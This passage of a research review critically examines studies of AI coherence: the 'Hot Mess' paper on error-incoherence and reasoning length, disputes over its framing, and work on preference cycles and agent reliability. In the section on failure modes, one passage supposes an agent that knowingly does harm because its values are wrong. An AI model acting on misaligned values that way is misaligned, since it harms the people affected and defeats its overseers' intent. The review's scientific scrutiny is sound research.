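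The safety questions are weaker evidence, partly because what models say they would do may differ from what they do. For the multiple-choice version, Hägele and colleagues left out the sets of questions that showed no noticeable trend, so we can't judge from the remaining sets how common the trend is. They also print one question about being disconnected on which Sonnet 4 kept switching between the two answers, but they chose it because its variance was among the highest in the data.

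In an open-ended version, they removed the answer options and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Here they show results for every set, and the embeddings varied more when models reasoned longer, with a few exceptions. But this measures total variation, not variation's share of the error, because an open-ended question has no single right answer to compare with.

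### Does length cause the inconsistency?

To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those shorter and those longer than the median for that question, so both halves contained the same questions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. The same happened on the software problems when they split the attempts by number of actions.

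For example, suppose a model answers two questions, each with two options. On its short attempts, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. On its long attempts, it gets the first right two-thirds of the time and the second right one-third of the time. Its accuracy is 50% in both cases, but in the Brier version its error-incoherence is 0 on the short attempts and 0.44 on the long ones.

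This is the best evidence in the paper, because neither the difficulty of the questions nor a change in overall accuracy explains it. Still, it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because it is already switching between two answers.

The paper comes closest to an experiment on whether length itself causes inconsistency when it varies reasoning budgets, settings that let a user make a model reason more or less. Examples are low, medium and high for OpenAI's models, or limits of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, a bigger budget should have raised error-incoherence. On GPQA, a bigger budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, and it improved accuracy. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with more room to reason backtrack more and catch more of their mistakes, but the companies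 don't publish how the budgets work.

Hägele and colleagues also cite an experiment that suggests the opposite. Ghosal and colleagues (2025) forced models to keep reasoning by inserting the word "Wait", and the models' outputs became more variable. But an interrupted model may not behave like one that reasons at length on its own. Hägele and colleagues counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" unprompted, relative to the length of their reasoning, and found no clear link with error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive one on MMLU. The positive link would fit either explanation.

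*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a mechanism for the length effect. An agent might lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look for a danger it could easily have found, or understand the situation and do harm anyway because its values are wrong. The post predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency, and that the other two failures don't depend much on length. Researchers could test this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the agent's decision to see whether the failure disappears, but the post reports no such test.

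Lost instructions are a plausible cause of trouble in long programming tasks. They are a less obvious explanation for the length effect on exam questions, which are short and give the model little to forget. The other two failures seem likely to recur on every attempt, and if they do, they would count mostly as bias.

So a long attempt is a sign that the model might have answered differently on another try. This doesn't show that giving a model longer tasks would make it less consistent, and the results on reasoning budgets are a reason to be cautious about assuming so.

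### Larger models: easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes within each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Larger models also had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed flat or rose with size, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. They found similar results on GPQA.

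Bias and variance both shrank as the models grew. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions. Suppose a small model's squared bias and variance on some hard questions are both 0.4, and a model ten times the size has a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.3. Error-incoherence has then risen from 0.5 to 0.6, even though both bias and variance have fallen.

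The other two families only partly confirm this. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size in Gemma3 but not in Llama3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise in all three families. But when the scoring software couldn't read an answer from Gemma3 or Llama3, Hägele and colleagues recorded it as equal probabilities for every option. A model whose answers were all unreadable would therefore have no variance and an error-incoherence of 0. If small models write more unreadable answers, part of the rise may be due only to larger models following the answer format better.

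Model size also affected error-incoherence less than reasoning length did. Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence on GPQA questions where they reasoned for equally long, even though the larger models got more of those questions right. Among the frontier models, Sonnet 4 was more coherent than the two OpenAI models on some tasks and less coherent on others, as David Johnston pointed out in the comments on RobertM's post.

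### A network that imitates an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of their own to test whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. The networks had to find the lowest point of a valley in four dimensions, described by

*f*(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *b*)<sup>T</sup> *A* (*x* − *b*),

where *x* is the current position, *b* is the lowest point, and the matrix *A* sets how steeply the valley curves in each direction. The steepest direction curved 50 times as sharply as the shallowest, which makes such a valley awkward to descend.

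A hand-written program went down the valley from 20,000 random starting points, always taking a step of length 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent. The networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the program's next step from its current position. They read and wrote positions as strings of digits, much as a language model reads and writes words. Hägele and colleagues then ran each network from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps, with each step starting where the network's previous step had ended.

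Larger networks followed the program's path for longer and ended closer to the bottom. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of steps within a single descent, although the smaller networks eventually stopped following the path and stalled, which limited their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

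However, variance has a different meaning in this experiment. For the language models, Hägele and colleagues measured variance across repeated attempts at one task. Here, that measure would have been zero for every network, because the networks used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next digit, so a network that started twice from the same point would follow the same path. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points.

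A completely systematic fault can look like variance under this measure. For example, a network descending a one-dimensional valley with its lowest point at 0 might make the same mistake every time, stopping 1 centimeter too early. It stops at −1 when it comes from the left and at +1 when it comes from the right. The average of its final positions is 0, so it has no bias and its error-incoherence is 1.

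Some of the remaining variance may also come from the program the networks copied. A program whose steps all have the same length will usually step over the lowest point instead of landing on it, so even a perfect copy would end up slightly scattered around the bottom.

RobertM instead objects that the small networks missed the bottom of the valley because they couldn't reach it, not because they were optimizing for something else, so their bias is nothing like the misaligned goals that worry safety researchers. He thinks the result offers almost no evidence about superintelligent AI. Johnston replied that it is at least some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good general optimizers, but that how strong it is remains an open question.

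RobertM's objection seems right for this experiment. The program the networks imitated had only one goal, so the networks had no wrong goal to learn. A toy experiment that tested the dispute would need two different goals that earn the same reward, as in CoinRun.

### What the arithmetic could produce by itself

For two-option questions, the score is 1 − Σ*e*²/Σ*e*, which depends only on the error rates *e*, so some trends could appear without any change in how erratic a model is. The table shows the score when every question in a group has the same error rate.

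| Comparison | Error rate on each question | Score from the formula | What Hägele and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, from easier to harder questions | 10% → 50% | 0.90 → 0.50 | Rises |
| Hard questions, from smaller to larger model | 90% → 50% | 0.10 → 0.50 | Flat or rises, noisily |
| Easy questions, from smaller to larger model | 5% → 1% | 0.95 → 0.99 | Falls |

The rise in incoherence on hard questions could come entirely from how the score is calculated. A small model that is nearly always wrong gets a low incoherence score, while a larger one that is right half the time gets a higher score. The larger model is better by any ordinary standard, so its higher score is a poor basis for saying that larger models are less coherent.

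The other two results are the opposite of what we'd expect from the arithmetic alone, so we can infer something about how the errors are distributed. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors must be concentrated on a few questions that they almost always get wrong. One possible reason is mistakes in the answer key. In the earlier example of a 100-question test with two wrong answers in its key, a model that slips 5% of the time scores 0.67. A larger model that slips only 1% of the time would score 0.33, because the two bad questions would account for most of its apparent errors. We don't know how much answer-key mistakes affect the results on the real tests.

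Wrong answer keys could also help explain why error-incoherence is higher on questions that take longer. Models make few errors on easy questions, so wrong keys account for a large share of those errors, but a small share of the many errors on hard questions. But wrong keys can't easily explain the difference between short and long attempts at the same question, since both are scored against the same key.

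A commenter on RobertM's post called the length result trivially obvious. The commenter argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that there is no reason for consistent misalignment to increase with difficulty, so variance must make up a larger share of the error. Hägele and colleagues also call the result "perhaps unsurprising". But the commenter assumes that every mistake is variance, and mistakes that a model repeats on every attempt are not. A student who never learned long division gets many more sums wrong on a hard test, and may get them wrong in the same way each time.

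These calculations are only a guide to the real data. The actual questions had four options, and the frontier models stated probabilities, so their scores didn't depend on error rates alone. It would help to know how often each model departs from its usual answer, separately for questions it usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. Hägele and colleagues report that a model changed its answer at least once on a large share of GPQA questions, but this measure treats one odd answer in 30 attempts the same as 15.

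### Averaging several attempts

Ensembling (combining several attempts into one answer) lowered error-incoherence more reliably than a bigger reasoning budget did. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance of the averages fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same.

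This shows how much averaging can help, but it isn't a discovery about language models, since statistical theory predicts it for any set of independent attempts. Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3.

| Attempts averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.09 |

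Averaging 32 attempts cuts the total error to about a quarter, and nearly all the remaining error is systematic. Averaging therefore makes a system more accurate and its remaining errors more consistent, including any that come from a wrong goal. Averaging doesn't help with actions that an agent can't undo. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect, but they tested only averaging and reasoning budgets.

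### The dispute over emphasis

The paper's abstract reports that in several settings "larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM calls this technically true but selective, because in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with model size. In Gemma3, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. The upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise to him.

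RobertM went further in his first version, saying that coherence increased with model size in almost every experiment. Johnston said this was false and pointed to the frontier models and to one set of safety questions on which Claude Opus 4 was less coherent than the smaller Sonnet 4. RobertM agreed that he had been sloppy and changed the wording. He had meant only the experiments on model size, and he thought the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence rises with the length of a task.

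Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance of evidence depends on how one weighs the experiments. In two of the three settings in the paper's summary of the evidence on size, error-incoherence rises robustly with intelligence, while the results for the third, Qwen3 on MMLU, are mixed. He concluded that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed task, but that the effect of task length is "extremely robust". He expects smarter models' errors to become less coherent overall because people will give those models more complex tasks.

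But counting two positive settings against one mixed one gives too much weight to the evidence that bears least on the question. The positive settings are the 2023 survey, which collected opinions, and the imitation optimizer, whose variance comes from different starting points. Only the mixed setting includes measurements of how a language model's answers vary between attempts. RobertM has the better case about the abstract's emphasis, but the data fit Sohl-Dickstein's more careful statement that size doesn't *consistently* make errors more coherent.

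Sohl-Dickstein's forecast also depends on the length effect continuing well beyond the tasks in the study, none of which gave an agent more than an hour. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that, even setting aside disputes about framing and definitions, the experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined. That criticism seems fair when applied to the forecast, because the same results would appear if long reasoning were only a symptom of uncertainty. In that case, if a future model could handle a long task with ease, any errors it made might be quite consistent.

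### Later versions, and no replication

After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised both the blog post and the paper. In the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the current paper, they write that the models' *failures* become more incoherent, which is what the experiments measured. Both versions include the sentence about larger models in several settings, and in both they predict that advanced AI is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

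The blog post changed more. The original said the results "are evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, while the revised version calls them "a piece of evidence". A new paragraph on limitations replaced a warning that unpredictable AI can still be dangerous. The post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and calls the result on length the most robust finding. But a caption still describes larger and more intelligent systems as "often more incoherent in their errors".

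No one seems to have published a replication on later models. The code and data are public, so other researchers could repeat the comparison of short and long attempts with current agents, on tasks that take days instead of minutes. If they also randomly varied how much time the agents had, they could find out whether longer work makes errors less consistent or whether agents work longer when they are unsure.

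## Do more capable models have more consistent preferences?

Measuring bias requires a right answer, and a choice between receiving a kayak and receiving a horse doesn't have one. But a model's choices can still agree or conflict with one another. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the preferences of more capable models contain fewer cycles like the one with the pizza toppings. This doesn't contradict the results on errors, since a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes. Later studies only partly support Mazeika and colleagues' claim.

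### From forced choices to a count of cycles

In all of these studies, a model must choose between two options, usually labeled A and B. Researchers repeat this for many pairs and vary which option comes first, so that neither gains from its position. They then look for scores for the options that would explain the choices. Most studies also count how often the choices form a cycle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

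Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 short descriptions. The outcomes included the model receiving a kayak or $500,000, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair, they asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they tested only some of them, favoring pairs whose scores were still close together. They asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options.

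To turn the choices into scores, they assume that the utility of an outcome *x* fluctuates around an average *μ*<sub>x</sub> with variance *σ*<sub>x</sub>². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If a horse has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the horse Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the observed choices. If those numbers also predict choices that the computer hasn't seen, a utility function describes the model well.

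To count cycles, they pick three outcomes at random and compute the probability that the model's choices among them go in a circle. Even a model with a perfectly consistent ranking will produce some cycles if it doesn't always follow the ranking:

| How often the model picks the higher-ranked option of a pair | Chance of a cycle among three options |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% |
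| 99% | 1% |

A fall in cycles can therefore mean that a model's ranking has become more consistent, or only that its answers have become steadier.

### Larger models, fewer cycles

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. They measured capability by score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, as Hägele and colleagues did. The probability of a preference cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, fell sharply as scores rose, to below 1% for the largest models. Larger models also chose more decisively, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. The main text mentions 23 models and an appendix lists 33, from a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

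The team also tested whether models score gambles as expected utility theory requires. A model's score for "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" should be halfway between its scores for the two prizes. In other cases the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, its score for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of its scores for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. The gap between a gamble's score and the weighted average of its outcomes' scores shrank as models improved. For gambles with unstated probabilities, the correlation between MMLU score and the size of this gap was −0.68, where −1 is a perfect negative linear relationship and 0 is none.

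Choices between A and B might reveal little about what a model does when it can answer freely. So Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether each model named the option with its highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, and smaller ones less often. The two kinds of answer are therefore connected, but only loosely, since even the largest models often named something else.

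One reason to be careful with these trends is that the weakest models may not have understood the options. A model with half a billion parameters may have only a vague idea of what a national carbon tax is, so its choices about one will be partly random. Larger models understand more of the options and choose less randomly, which would reduce cycles even if nothing else about their preferences had changed.

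The scores seem to reflect what the options mean rather than how they are presented. They stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or placed the question inside a long programming task. However, they report these checks only for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, so we can't tell whether this stability also increases with capability.

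### When a model always answers "A"

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference in a forced choice by always answering "A". Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" when it had no clear preference.

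Averaging over both orders turns either habit into a 50–50 split. Scores fitted to these averages predicted models' other choices much better than scores fitted without averaging. This is good evidence that a model with position bias can still have preferences, but weaker evidence that it is indifferent when its answers split 50–50. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it kept answering "A", it would have a preferential gap instead, like the person who can't choose between the egg and the album. The example includes only much larger price changes.

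### Models that have to do what they choose

Saying that it would prefer a kayak has no consequences for a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made models carry out the tasks they chose. Economists call preferences that people show through such choices "revealed", as opposed to "stated".

The researchers tested 20 models from ten providers. Many score near the maximum on MMLU, so the researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the models' scores ranged from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In one experiment, a model chose which of two questions to answer and then answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. A tenth category contained questions invented to elicit what models write when they can write about anything.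 In another experiment, the model chose between two workplace tasks from GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, and began the work. The researchers stopped it after 300 tokens without having warned it.

On the Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Using six other measures of capability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and the model's release date, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. So the claim that cycles become rarer as capability increases doesn't depend on stated preferences, one list of outcomes or one measure of capability.

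The result for workplace tasks is much less secure, because of position bias. Wang and colleagues showed each pair in a random order and counted cycles in the models' actual choices. Under this method, a model that always picks the first task would have cycles in about a quarter of all sets of three, the same as one choosing at random. Some models came close to always picking the first task. Given two equally attractive workplace tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had odds of about 257 to 1 of picking the first.

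Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that had a strong position bias, meaning they would pick the favored position at least 76% of the time between equally attractive options. On the Quora-style questions, 14 models remained and the correlation weakened only to −0.60. On the workplace tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was −0.25. Five of the seven models removed from the workplace comparison scored below 25 on the index, so much of the original trend may have come from weak models whose choices depended more on position than on the task. With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with anything from a strong downward trend (about −0.7) to a modest upward one (about 0.35).

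The researchers consider the results with all 20 models more representative. They argue that it shouldn't matter whether cycles come from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function, since the choices are incoherent either way. This is reasonable if the worry is exploitation, because a trader who knows that a model takes whatever comes first can put the bad deal first. But if we want to know whether more capable models have more consistent *values*, the results without the biased models are more informative, because we learn little about a model's values from its habit of answering "A". The workplace experiment gives hardly any evidence that more capable models have more consistent values.

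Reasoning may also explain part of the trend. The six lowest-scoring models in the study answered without reasoning first, while the six highest-scoring models could all reason. On the workplace tasks, position bias averaged 101 Elo points among the reasoning models and 417 among the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model consider both options more fully. Their correlations can't show whether cycles become rarer because models are more capable in general or because developers have trained the newer ones to reason before answering.

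Other research on revealed preferences is less favorable. According to Wang and colleagues, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin et al., 2026) compared models' revealed preferences with their stated ones and found only moderate internal coherence.

### Few cycles, but sensitive to the menu

A model can avoid cycles and still break other rules of consistent choice. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning.

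When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. Eleven of the models did so at least 95.7% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7% of the time. Choosing randomly between the first and third would have given 50%. After the researchers corrected for position bias, none of the models preferred a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk. But this was an easier test than ranking kayaks against carbon taxes, because a model could pass by applying one simple formula to two numbers.

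The models did worse when details that shouldn't matter changed. When offered two identical portfolios, many almost always picked the one in the same position. Buchanan and Foster regard this as harmless, since the model gets the same portfolio either way. They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and in risk. A consistent chooser would ignore it, but its presence changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two to the other. On their index, 1 means the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other didn't change, and 0.5 means they changed threefold. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92.

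The study doesn't test whether consistency rises with capability, but it includes three pairs of models from the same family and generation, so we can compare the smaller model in each pair with the larger one.

| Smaller → larger model | Preferences without a cycle | Odds unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.920 → 0.763 |
| Qwen3 8B → 14B | 0.957 → 0.983 | 0.644 → 0.322 |
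| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.586 → 0.301 |

The larger model avoided cycles at least as well as the smaller one in all three pairs, but adding a worse third option changed its odds more. The second result is limited evidence of inconsistency, because a model that reacts strongly to small differences in value will have large swings in its odds even if the extra option barely changes how it values the others. The index therefore tends to give worse scores to decisive models. Still, the comparison shows that whether larger models are more consistent can depend on which rule of consistency one picks.

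Training can also change a model's consistency without making it larger. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios with a particular attitude to risk. The trained versions treated identical portfolios almost perfectly alike, scoring about 0.99 instead of 0.84.

### Improving one option step by step

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) challenges the claim about scale most directly. It alters outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used. If a model prefers a decent generator to a kayak, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the kayak. If such a model prefers the excellent generator to the decent one but the kayak to the excellent one, its preferences form a cycle.

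For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a "ladder" of seven rungs. The researchers had GPT-5.5 check that each rung was better than the one below, and kept 100 of the 146 ladders. They compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each, half in one order and half in the other. This required about 420,000 choices from each model.

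There are 3,000 curves per model, and each shows how often the model picked the seven versions of one outcome over a fixed alternative. A curve passes if it never falls from one version to the next, a property called strict monotonicity. For instance, a curve that rises from 10% to 50% over the first four versions and then drops to 48% fails, even if it rises again. On average, 59.5% of a model's curves passed.

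| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning affected the consistency of preferences more than size did. Nano, the smallest model, did better with reasoning than the full-sized model did without it. Mini beat the full-sized model both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model's preferences more coherent than its teacher's.

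Outside that family, reasoning had smaller effects, and it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid by almost nine points. Size also predicted scores poorly there. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest capability score in Wang and colleagues' study, passed on 60.0% of its curves without reasoning. GPT-5.4, which tied for the highest, passed on 58.6% even with reasoning.

The biggest difference in the ladder study was between two versions of GLM-4.5. The version trained only to predict text passed on 10.1% of its curves, and the version trained further as an assistant passed on 79.5% without reasoning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers calculated the first version's preferences from its token probabilities instead of collecting its answers. But it suggests that later training has a large effect on this kind of consistency.

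### How much a failed ladder shows

Strict monotonicity is a harsh standard because a curve has six steps and a fall at any one of them is enough to fail. If a model got each step right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass on only about 61% of its curves, close to the average in the study. A model can also fail without reversing any preference. It fails if it picks one version over the kayak 95% of the time and a better version 90% of the time, even though it clearly prefers both to the kayak.

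Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is strict, and they added more lenient ones. On about 95% of the ladders, a version's place helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. So the models responded to the improvements, but not reliably enough to keep all seven versions in order.

In another respect the test is too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always picks the kayak, however good the generator gets, never has a falling curve. Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning on, but only 58% of its average curves had a statistically clear upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also reduced this share in all three GPT-5.4 models, from 86% to 77% for Nano, while raising the share of curves that never fell. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from models sticking to one answer more often, rather than ordering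 the options better.

The sampling settings may also have exaggerated some reversals. Ajayi and colleagues set sampling randomness to zero, so a model without reasoning gives its most probable answer nearly every time. If it favors the generator over the kayak by 51% to 49%, it will almost always pick the generator, and if a small change in wording shifts the balance to 49–51, it will almost always pick the kayak. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used ordinary sampling, where the same shift would barely change how often the model picks each item.

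The ladders may be flawed. GPT-5.5 also checked whether each step changed only the property it was supposed to change. Of the 146 ladders, 9 clearly passed, 22 clearly failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check. They also report that models did best on ladders about life and species and worst on those about religion and personal freedom. They suggest that models have absorbed people's disagreements about the last two, but the final set has only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, which is too few to support that explanation.

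Poorly ordered ladders can't be the main problem, because when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the intended better one between 91% and 99% of the time. In the GPT-5.4 family, consistency on these direct comparisons increased with size. Without reasoning, Nano made no mistakes on 24 of the 100 ladders, Mini on 56 and the full-sized model on 70. With reasoning, the figures were 64, 79 and 85. The larger models were better at recognizing that an excellent generator beats a decent one, but the full-sized model was worse than Mini at applying this order when comparing the generators with something else, such as a kayak.

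### Why the studies disagree

A ranking fitted to a fixed list can be perfectly consistent for reasons unrelated to values. If a model always picked the longer description, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function equal to the number of letters would predict all of them. But if someone improved the generator from "very unreliable" to "good", the model would become less likely to choose it because the new description is shorter. The ladder test would reveal this rule, while counting cycles on the original list would not.

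Extreme options also reduce the number of cycles. Every option in a cycle beats one option and loses to another, so an option that always wins or always loses can't be part of one. In Wang and colleagues' study, nearly every model preferred the invented questions. If a model always chose them, 30% of the possible sets of three could not contain a cycle, however inconsistent its other choices were. An asteroid that devastates the Earth, at the bottom of the other list, probably has the same effect.

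Mazeika and colleagues went beyond a fixed list by including gambles. A gamble's score has to match a calculation from the scores of its prizes, so a model that picks by length would do badly. Ajayi and colleagues reply that such tests still only check whether preferences over a given set of outcomes fit together, not whether they carry over when a reason for choosing an outcome becomes stronger. This understates what the gambles test, since they are themselves new options. But the ladders test something that matters more for trust. Users can't check a model's preferences about every situation in advance, so they need to know whether its choice in one case predicts its choice in a slightly different one.

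The range of models tested also matters. Mazeika and colleagues included many very small ones, and much of their trend could come from the difference between models that barely understand the options and models that do understand them. Among models that all understand the options, differences in training and in the use of reasoning may outweigh differences in general ability. That would explain why GPT-5.4 Mini can outperform its larger version on the ladders, and why the trend on workplace tasks nearly disappears without the models that mostly chose by position. To test this, researchers could run the ladders on a single family of models that differ only in size.

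A failed ladder also doesn't prove that a model could lose money to a money pump. Suppose the model has a preferential gap between generators and kayaks, and picks more or less arbitrarily when it has to choose. Its curves would rise and fall as the generator improved, and its choices would be hard to predict. But nobody could exploit the gap if the model followed Thornley's policy of never taking something worse than an option it had already turned down.

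## Consistency over repeated runs and long tasks

An agent can rank outcomes without cycles and still do the same task well on one attempt and badly on the next. When researchers give an agent the same task several times, the results vary a lot, and newer models are only slightly more consistent than older ones. The tasks that agents can finish have become much longer, however. Some critics of the hot mess hypothesis regard this as growth in coherence, since an agent that keeps losing track of its aim would struggle to finish a week's work.

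### The same task, five times

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent works at an airline's customer-service desk. Each agent tried every task five times.

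The study measures run-to-run consistency in several ways. For outcomes, if an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its score on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score for resources falls as cost, running time and similar quantities vary more between runs, relative to their averages.

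Two further scores compare the actions themselves. The first is based only on how often each type of action occurs, and the second also takes account of the order. Suppose an agent searches the web, opens a file and runs a calculation, and on the next run opens the file before searching. The mix of actions is identical, so the first score is 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two changes, so the second score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

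Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. The agents chose much the same types of action on each run but varied the order. Two runs with the same sequence of actions must also have the same mix, so the mix will always be at least as consistent as the order, and only the size of the difference is informative. An agent can also change the order of its actions without changing its aim.

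Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's reliability by combining its consistency, how well it copes with faults and rephrased instructions, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months, this score improved only slightly while accuracy rose substantially. The gains in reliability were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Consistency was one of the components that improved little.

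Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and therefore vary more. Another explanation for the outcome results is how consistency is scored. A model that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score, and it loses points as soon as it starts to succeed occasionally. An agent whose success rate on every task rises from 20% to 80% scores 0.36 both before and after.

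The sampling settings may also hide some progress. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling where they could, but reasoning models, which include many of the newer models, don't allow this and ran with their usual randomness. These newer models may have had to be steadier in other respects to match the older ones in consistency.

### Easy questions, sixteen answers

Erratic results are more surprising on easy tasks than on hard ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer every question in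 a family correctly four times out of four, which takes 16 correct answers.

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but got whole families right only 80.5% to 92.4% of the time. For the weakest model, the figures were 68.7% and 18.6%. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

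These failure rates aren't typical of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong at least once. A single person also missed some, correctly answering 90.8% of the original questions (one per family).

We can also use the published figures to test roughly whether better models' remaining failures are more erratic. Dividing the chance of failing four attempts in a row by the chance of failing one gives the probability that a failure will repeat on three more attempts.

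| Model | Fails one attempt | Fails four in a row | Chance that a failure repeats three more times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.4% | 10.6% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |

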